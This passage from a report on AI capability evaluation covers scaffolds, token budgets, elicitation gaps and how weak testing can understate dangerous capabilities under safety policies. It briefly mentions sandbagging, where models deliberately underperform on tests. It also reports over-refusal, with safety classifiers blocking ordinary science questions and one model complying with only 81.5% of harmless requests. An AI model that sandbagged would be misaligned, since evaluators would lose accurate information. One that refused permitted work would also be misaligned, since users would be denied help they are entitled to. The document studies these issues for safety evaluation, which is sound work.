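People can also stand in for a missing component. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends that testers help an agent past incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server. Such help is practical for a few long tasks but not for hundreds of short ones.

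Further training can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out. METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. With a simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model completed about 5%. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but this eight-point gain was not statistically significant.

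METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, large further gains are hard to find. It cautioned that it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's training. It also noted that it couldn't train the model's weights directly and had tried only some of the known techniques, so larger gains may have been possible. Two public scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one, which shows how easily a tester can lower a score by accident.

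Unlike prompting, training can overstate what a model could already do, because it can teach a skill as well as reveal one. If a model reads charts well after training on a million charts, it may not have been able to read them before. Improvement after a small amount of training on general instructions is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a model shows only occasionally. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But repeated attempts also allow more lucky guesses, as does pooling several models. On a question with four options, random guessing gives at least one correct answer in ten attempts 94% of the time. Counting any success is reasonable only if the user can tell which attempt is correct, for example by running a program.

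If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on p, the chance of success per attempt, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 45% for five attempts and 5% for 60. The limit applies only to the set-up that failed, so 60 attempts without a zoom tool can't show how often the model would succeed with one.

#### Projecting gains from a larger budget

A fixed token limit can also stop a model before it finishes. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), such a limit lowers scores most on the longest tasks because it cuts them off first. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none of the models it tested completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that in other AISI tests, models solved about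 8% of cybersecurity tasks only with more than 10 million tokens.

Evaluators who can't afford a large budget can measure performance at several smaller ones and extend the trend. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used, with no plateau. If c is the budget, this relationship is

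A(c) ≈ a + b·log₁₀(c).

A system that scores 40% with 100,000 tokens and 50% with a million would then score about 60% with ten million. The formula has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. It can also miss a sudden jump, such as when a model can complete a task only with more than 30 million tokens. A plateau doesn't prove that there is a limit. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but they used 2023 models and scaffolds.

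*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses results from many models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, a high level of performance that models have reached after further training. A model far below that level is a candidate for more elicitation. But if all developers have overlooked the same technique, the estimate will be too low for every model.

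### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting gains into the extra training computation that would have the same effect. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. Their method has four steps:

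1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance p* with the improvement, such as a new tool.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, and a tool adds 7. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(7/10), or about 5, meaning the tool raises the score as much as training with five times the compute.

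Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, so they could often calculate only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on several sets of questions, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. Prompting models to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Most of the improvements they studied gave gains of more than 5, and training a model to use an improvement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

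These multipliers are easy to over-interpret. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 2 points instead of 10, the same 7-point improvement would be equivalent to about 3,200 times the compute. A large multiplier can therefore mean that more ordinary training barely helps on that benchmark. The gain can also be limited to certain tasks. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions, but it brought no gain on many other language benchmarks.

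The multiplier can also change with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute, because some improvements in training methods help large models more than small ones. A multiplier from 2023 therefore shouldn't be applied to a current model without a new measurement. For a pair of models, the measure is also ambiguous, because it isn't clear which model's training compute should be C.

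### Deciding which failures to repair

An evaluator who wants more than a single-prompt score has to decide which failures to fix. In guidelines from March 2024, METR (2024) recommended working on a development set of tasks first, and then running the system on a separate test set. Evaluators would sort failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and have an easy general fix, such as a broken tool or an answer in the wrong format. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test.
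- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. Evaluators should try to correct them on the development set but leave any that remain in the test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and harms others. Evaluators can treat them as spurious, or fix them on the development set and accept whatever failures remain.

On a chart test, accidentally cutting off the question would be a spurious failure, and following the wrong curve even in an enlarged view would probably be a real one. Using up the budget by carefully inspecting every part of the chart would be a tradeoff.

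METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success. The result is then an estimate of what the system could do rather than a strict lower bound, because the run might have failed later for another reason. Fixing the problem and rerunning the task avoids this. METR also recommends that evaluators read every failed test run, declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and let another team try to improve it. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

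AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers similar topics but puts more emphasis on experimental design. AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of development, and share both positive and negative results. Negative results help estimate the gap, because knowing that ten techniques failed and one succeeded is better evidence of the remaining potential than knowing only about the success.

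### What published tests leave out

Few academic papers contain enough detail for readers to judge how hard the researchers tried to get the best performance from a model. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose "publication elicitation gap" came up earlier, examined 18,574 papers for the September 2026 revision of their audit, first published in May. They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, from 2024.

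The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Most papers didn't say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed they took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with usable dates, the median gap was only 3.52 points. More careful researchers may be more likely both to state the date and to use a recent model, but the assumed delay also matters, since changing it moved the overall median from 3.83 to 14.84.

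Papers often left out test settings too. Among papers with available full text, 21.2% of those testing a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had any. Only 1.18% reported every setting that applied to their model. A missing detail doesn't prove that the set-up was weak, since the researchers may have used tools without reporting it. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

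They found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. But the delay affects the two kinds of paper differently, because a 2024 model's success at a task is still proof in 2026 that AI can do it, while its failure may not be evidence of what current systems can do.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe Apollo Research's "evals gap" as the difference between what a model can do and what it does for a naive tester. Apollo Research used the term more broadly, to mean that there are fewer good evaluations than safety decisions require. Poor elicitation was one of several causes, along with missing tests and tests that covered only a few of the ways a risk could arise.

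### Whose capability a pipeline measures

In Be My Eyes, DeepSeek-R1 and its small perceiver together scored about 13 points higher on MMMU than either did alone. Dividing the credit by removing one model at a time fails in simple cases. If neither model can answer any chart question alone, but together they answer 60%, removing either one lowers the score by 60 points. The two models would then get 120 points of credit for a 60-point score.

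The score measures the two models together, but it also supports a conditional claim about each one. DeepSeek-R1 can answer many of these questions when it receives descriptions as good as those from its perceiver, and the perceiver can supply descriptions that help a strong reasoner answer them. Testing each model with other partners shows how far each claim extends. If the score drops sharply with a different perceiver, the original result provides little evidence of what the reasoner can do in general.

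#### Models or systems

It is useful to score the model itself because developers train and release models, and thousands of products may then use the same one with different scaffolds. A standard set-up also makes it easier to tell whether a new model is better than the last. METR's results with Claude Code and Codex suggest that a simple common scaffold can sometimes allow this comparison without limiting strong models' performance.

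People, however, use models as part of larger systems. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context of use. B can't be determined by testing M alone unless S and C are fixed or don't matter. They tested whether a scaffold could make three models help users check the models' answers. The scaffold raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. Their subject was alignment rather than capability, but the GAIA results show the same kind of interaction between model and scaffold. After analysing data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues concluded that in some cases asking which scaffold is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model is running.

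A scaffold may give a system abilities that the model alone lacks, rather than only revealing abilities the model already had. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to match the performance of a scaffolded teacher without using the scaffold. Models the same size as the teacher performed worse, though larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning can't.

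The choice depends on what the evaluator means by capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is unclear whether trying includes asking another model for help when a text-only language model is given a task with images. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every score depends on such assumptions and that evaluators should state them. Evaluators can report one score with a plain standard scaffold and another with the best scaffold they found. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, makes the same suggestion for METR's time horizons.

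#### Measuring the engineer

A critic could object that a score from an elaborate pipeline mostly reflects the work of the person who built it. With enough effort, an engineer could write separate instructions for every type of chart, and a weak model would only have to follow them. Differences in tuning effort can also be mistaken for differences in ability between models. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main time-horizon paper, and less on the others.

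The objection is strong when the pipeline includes the engineer's knowledge of the test. METR's guidelines suggest that evaluators can fairly provide facts they could include in every prompt, such as how a tool works, but not hints that only one task needs. For example, a pipeline could include a general instruction to enlarge small text, but not a note that a certain chart's axis starts at 50.

The objection is weaker if the engineer finishes the pipeline before seeing the test questions and the pipeline also works on charts from new sources. Evaluators can also ask several engineers to build pipelines for the same model and compare the gains. If the gains are similar, they depend little on who built the pipeline. When a model writes its own cropping script, as recent models often do, the engineer contributes very little to the result.

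Sometimes the evaluator also wants to measure the engineer's contribution. AISI varies its elicitation to represent users with different technical skills and resources, since a skilled team may get far more out of a model than a beginner can. In that case, the evaluator should report the engineering time as part of the budget.

### A reporting template

Several groups have proposed standards for reporting evaluations. Jo and Wilson offer an "evaluation card" for stating modelling assumptions, and Gringras and Salahshoor have a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. For chained systems, five fields cover the details that most affect the score. The example is an invented test of 300 questions about river-level charts.

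| Field | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Models | Perceiver P, a VLM, and reasoner R, which receives only text; exact versions, reasoning settings and test dates |
| Scaffold | R can ask P up to four questions, and P can zoom; all prompts and code are public and date from before the test |
| Budget | At most $0.40 per question, plus two weeks of one engineer's time on 100 other charts |
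| Attempts | One per question; the evaluators repeat a run after a crash but never after a wrong answer |
| Controls | P with one prompt; P with the zoom tool and the same budget; R without charts; R with oracle descriptions |

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| R without charts | 9% |
| P with one prompt | 31% |
| P with the zoom tool | 47% |
| P and R together | 55% |
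| R with oracle descriptions | 84% |

The zoom tool raised P's score from 31% to 47%, so the best estimate of P's elicitation gap at $0.40 per question is at least 16 points. The pair scored 24 points above P's baseline, but only 8 points above P with the zoom tool. If the pair correctly answered 54 questions that P with the tool got wrong, and got 30 wrong that P with the tool answered correctly, the standard error of that 8-point lead is about 3 points, so R probably helps.

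Oracle descriptions raised R's score by another 29 points, which suggests that most of the pair's remaining errors come from reading or describing the charts. The 16% of questions that R still missed may require better reasoning or knowledge of rivers, or may have faulty answer keys. The evaluators can report that the pair answers at least about half of these questions within the budget. The 31% baseline doesn't show that P is unable to read the other charts.

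## What this means for safety evaluations

Safety evaluators use test scores to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards against weapons development or cyberattacks. If they mistake a weak baseline score for the limit of what the model can do, a dangerous model can reach the public without those safeguards.

### How a score becomes a decision

A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator no longer considers the existing safeguards adequate. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to restrict how people could use the model and protect it better against theft. If Anthropic couldn't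 show that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Nobody can test this ability directly, because that would mean having volunteers build a weapon. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as exam questions, simulated attacks, or laboratory trials with harmless materials. They compare the score with a cutoff, often the average for human experts, and treat a score below it as evidence that the current safeguards are enough.

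Governments have begun to build on this method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers to define measurable tiers of risk, to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

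When a developer underestimates a dangerous capability, other people bear most of the harm, which may be irreversible, whereas a customer who underestimates a product loses some performance and can switch later. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. A score that is too low could also make a model easier to steal, because under the Code, developers don't have to meet the security commitments for a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

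### Where images enter

Several tests used in these decisions include images. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. A question can have several correct options, and the model must select all of them. In the 2025 paper that introduced the test, Götting and colleagues reported average scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 43.8% for OpenAI's o3.

Developers don't always run the whole test. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company tested its new model, Beam, only on the text part, where experts score 21.1%. That left out the 172 of 279 questions that need images. The result is no evidence of how Beam would do on those questions with a perceiver attached. This matters more for Beam than for most models, because anyone can download it and pair it with an open VLM, much as Huang and colleagues paired DeepSeek-R1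 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A person using a model can also do what a scaffold does, such as rephrasing a question, enlarging part of an image or comparing several answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tests, including the virology test, with or without access to language models. The novices with models often matched or beat both experts and the models working alone. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate as the other novices, but this figure seems to be an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high.

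FigQA, part of the LAB-Bench set of biology research tasks, consists of questions about figures from scientific papers. Anthropic has reported FigQA scores both with and without a cropping tool, which is good practice given how much such tools helped on Chartography.

A model that operates a computer usually works from screenshots, so it relies on vision even when the task doesn't involve pictures. The Code lists computer use among the abilities that can create serious risks. Small improvements in reading the screen can have large effects. If a task takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.97, independently and with no chance to recover from a mistake, it finishes the task 40% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.99 per step raises the completion rate to 74%. Anthropic's standard tools for computer use include zooming, so an evaluation without it tests a weaker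 system than customers get.

### A 40% score against a 60% threshold

Suppose a developer will strengthen its safeguards if a model can answer 60% of 200 laboratory questions, most of which include images. The model scores 40% with a single prompt. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance alone can't explain the 20-point gap between the score and the threshold.

On similar tests, tools and better scaffolds have added 18 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8. This is an invented figure but a plausible one, since every gain from tools on Chartography was at least 31 points and DeepSeek-R1 gained about 13 on MMMU from its perceiver. The best estimate of what the model can reach is then 58%, still below the threshold. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that it can reach 60% is

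P(Z ≥ (60 − 40 − 18) / √(8² + 3.5²)) = P(Z ≥ 0.23) ≈ 41%,

where Z is a standard normal variable.

What the developer should do depends on the cost of each mistake. Let L be the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model with weak safeguards, C the cost of strengthening safeguards that were already adequate, and p the probability that the model is over the threshold. Strengthening them is the cheaper choice on average if

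p > C / (C + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly might be in a product comparison, p must exceed 50% to justify acting, so at 41% the developer can leave the safeguards alone. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as the other mistake, p needs to exceed only about 5%. At 41%, the developer should then either strengthen the safeguards or test the model more thoroughly before release. A developer who took the 40% score at face value would have done neither.

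### What the rules require of testers

Of the texts compared here, the Code has the most specific rules on elicitation. It commits developers to state-of-the-art techniques that minimise underelicitation, such as scaffolding, tools, extra computation, prompt engineering and further training. Developers must at least match the effort of people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools they expect others to use with it. Testing a model with a single prompt would not meet this standard if customers will run it with a zoom tool.

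The Code also requires that evaluation teams have enough time, computation and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. It suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Anthropic's own rules have become less specific over time, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows:

| Rules | Standard for elicitation | When the developer assesses again |
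|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Specific methods, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer | After three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Match the effort expected of potential adversaries | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements after training |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific standard | In a report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models |
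| EU Code, 2025 | State of the art, matching likely misusers and expected scaffolds | After material changes, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

(Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods.)

Anthropic said it made the change in 2024 because specific methods might go out of date. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its page of policy updates that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. It also lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

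The current policy still commits Anthropic to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But unlike the Code's more detailed rules, it doesn't give a reader a way to check whether a particular test included enough tools.

The other two large developers' positions are closer to the Code's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it treats any one-time result as a lower bound. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aim to equip models with scaffolding so that tests reflect the systems people are likely to build.

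Written rules are only useful if developers follow them and report enough for others to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared the published evaluations of eight developers, including these three, with the Code's elicitation standard. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results based on five attempts per task.

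US state laws work mainly through companies' own safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the article reports. Requiring developers to publish a framework doesn't in itself determine how hard they have to try in their tests.

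#### Combinations with other developers' models

Suppose one company's text-only model scores 25% on an image-based test of dangerous capabilities, another company's VLM scores 35%, and the two chained together score 62%. Both companies could truthfully report that their own model is below a 60% threshold, but a person with access to both models would have a system above it.

Neither the Code nor Anthropic's current policy explicitly requires testing such a pair. The Code comes closer, because it lists access to "other AI models/systems" as a possible source of risk and commits developers to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers. Since downloading an open VLM takes little skill, a reasonable reading is that a developer of a text-only model should test it with one. Anthropic's policy compares the risks of competitors' models with those of its own, but it doesn't call for testing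 the models in combination.

Testing every combination of models would be impractical, since twenty models make 190 pairs even before counting different prompts and tools. A developer needs to test only combinations that include its own model, and one or two of the strongest freely available partners would probably reveal most of the gain. The partner with the highest benchmark score may not be the best choice, as the CaptionQA results showed.

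#### Better scaffolds after release

A test before release can't include a scaffold that someone invents six months later. The Code addresses this by committing developers to update a model's report when they have reason to believe their case for its safety no longer holds. Its examples include access to new tools, more computation during use, new integrations with other software, and better evaluation methods. If the developer itself makes the change, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

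The six-monthly update is a weaker safeguard against outside improvements. It applies only to a developer's most capable models, and a developer can skip it if the model's capabilities and the ways it can be used have not changed. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold, a developer might argue that its model is the same as before. The Code's definition of elicitation counts against this argument, since it refers to the full range of capabilities that testers can likely attain.

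The Code allows developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations between full assessments to check whether a full reassessment is due. These evaluations don't have to meet the Code's elicitation standard. If they all use single prompts, they could also miss gains in the model's real performance from a new tool.

Another exemption lets a developer treat a new model as similarly safe if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an older, accepted model on a set of light benchmarks. The result of such a comparison can depend on the scaffold, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on BenchCAD. However, the Code requires these benchmarks to be state of the art, which should rule out the weakest comparisons.

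### When safeguards lower the score

A model can get no credit for a question it could answer because its safeguards block the question. Before a prompt reaches Claude Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers screen it for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. Depending on how an evaluator connects to the model, a flagged prompt either gets a refusal or goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

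*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, second on the leaderboard, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when those questions counted as failures.

Neither figure is Fable 5's own accuracy, but together they limit what it could be. Let f be the share of questions that the safeguards blocked, a the accuracy of Fable 5 on the rest, and b the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the blocked ones. If both scores come from the same set of answers, then

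(1 − f)·a = 55.56% and (1 − f)·a + f·b = 93.18%.

Subtracting gives f·b = 37.62%. Since neither accuracy can exceed 100%, f must be between 37.6% and 44.4%, and a, Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it received, must be at least 89%. Treating 55.56% as a measure of its scientific knowledge would seriously underestimate the model.

The effect is strongest in subjects where danger thresholds apply. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while its overall index, which covers many other subjects, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An evaluator who saw only the overall index could easily miss the refusals.

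The article points out that a score without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use, which is a fair objection to using that score as a guide for customers. To judge whether a model crosses a danger threshold, however, evaluators need to know what it could do if someone got around the classifiers or stole the model, and how hard either would be. The Code commits developers to giving evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards, and to comparing the risks of the fully elicited model with those that remain once the safeguards are in place.

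Models can also underperform deliberately on a test, which is known as sandbagging, and the Code requires developers to guard against that too.

### The case against assuming the worst

A high score on a danger test doesn't mean a model would help someone do harm. Many steps in making a biological weapon require equipment, materials and practical skill that no exam measures. The strongest evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use language models. These were frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

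The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

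These results contrast sharply with the large gains novices made on computer-based biology tests. The two kinds of test measure different things, and a model may be much better at answering questions about a procedure than at guiding a beginner through it. An evaluator who added an elicitation gap to an exam score and treated the total as a measure of danger could therefore greatly overestimate the danger.

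Yet the trial has its own elicitation problem. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. They may have missed useful help, such as with judging the health of their cells. But neither the number of images uploaded nor the amount of model use predicted success at growing cells, so the trial provides no evidence that uploading more images would have helped.

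The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Far fewer people finished the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results from all the tasks, they estimate that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against using the results to estimate the worst case, or what models could do with additional scaffolding and tools. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about a skilled user with a well-built system in late 2026.

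A second objection is cost. Each new tool, partner model and budget multiplies the number of tests, and a test with a long token budget costs more than a single prompt. A developer could spend months on elicitation while less careful competitors release similar models. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its current policy, which says that if one developer pauses to add safeguards and others continue, those with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the world could end up less safe.

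Overestimates also do harm. A developer that wrongly concludes its model is dangerous may delay useful work or block legitimate users. Fable 5's safeguards blocked more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions, which are ordinary science questions unrelated to any attack. In Reflection AI's safety tests, Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests. Frequent false alarms could also make staff and regulators take later warnings less seriously.

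### Safety margins and staged testing

These objections are good reasons not to treat every model as dangerous, but a single-prompt score still isn't a sound basis for declaring one safe. If benchmark scores overstate real-world danger, the developer should choose a better test or a higher threshold, and explain why. Relying on weak elicitation to offset the overstatement would be unsafe, because the two errors have different causes and may differ in size. A better scaffold could reduce the error from weak elicitation without changing the overstatement.

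A safety margin lets a developer act on uncertainty openly by strengthening its safeguards when the measured score comes within a set distance of the threshold. The Code requires such a margin and lists underelicitation as one of the uncertainties it should cover, but doesn't specify a size. Anthropic's early policy set a sixfold buffer, but the company later concluded that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

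The invented laboratory test shows how the margin depends on the quality of the testing. Suppose the developer wants less than a 5% chance that a model it clears is really over the threshold. If it has only a single-prompt score and an expected gain of 18 ± 8 points, it needs a margin of about 32 points. It could then clear only models that score below about 28%, and many harmless models would score higher than that.

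Now suppose the developer reruns the test with zoom, code and a partner model, and expects a further gain of only 4 ± 3 points. The margin shrinks to about 12 points, so the developer can clear any model that scores below about 48%. If the model that scored 40% with a single prompt scores 45% on the rerun, the chance that it could reach 60% is only about 1%, and the existing safeguards are enough. If it scores 55%, the chance is about 41%, and the developer needs stronger ones. Better elicitation therefore helps developers avoid unnecessary restrictions as well as missed dangers.

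Developers can also limit the expense by testing in stages, starting with a cheap test and a wide margin, then spending money on tools, partner models and long token budgets only for the models whose scores fall within that margin. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing. The first stage should include at least the common tools, or it may clear a model that needed further testing.

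A margin shrinks as scaffolds improve. If these improvements raise a released model's reachable score by g points a month, a margin of m points lasts m/g months. If the margin is 12 points and the score rises by 2 points a month, the developer should retest within six months, and sooner if a new tool causes a sudden jump. For a model that people can download, retesting can warn governments and potential targets but can't restore the safeguards, so the margin before release has to allow for many years of improvements.
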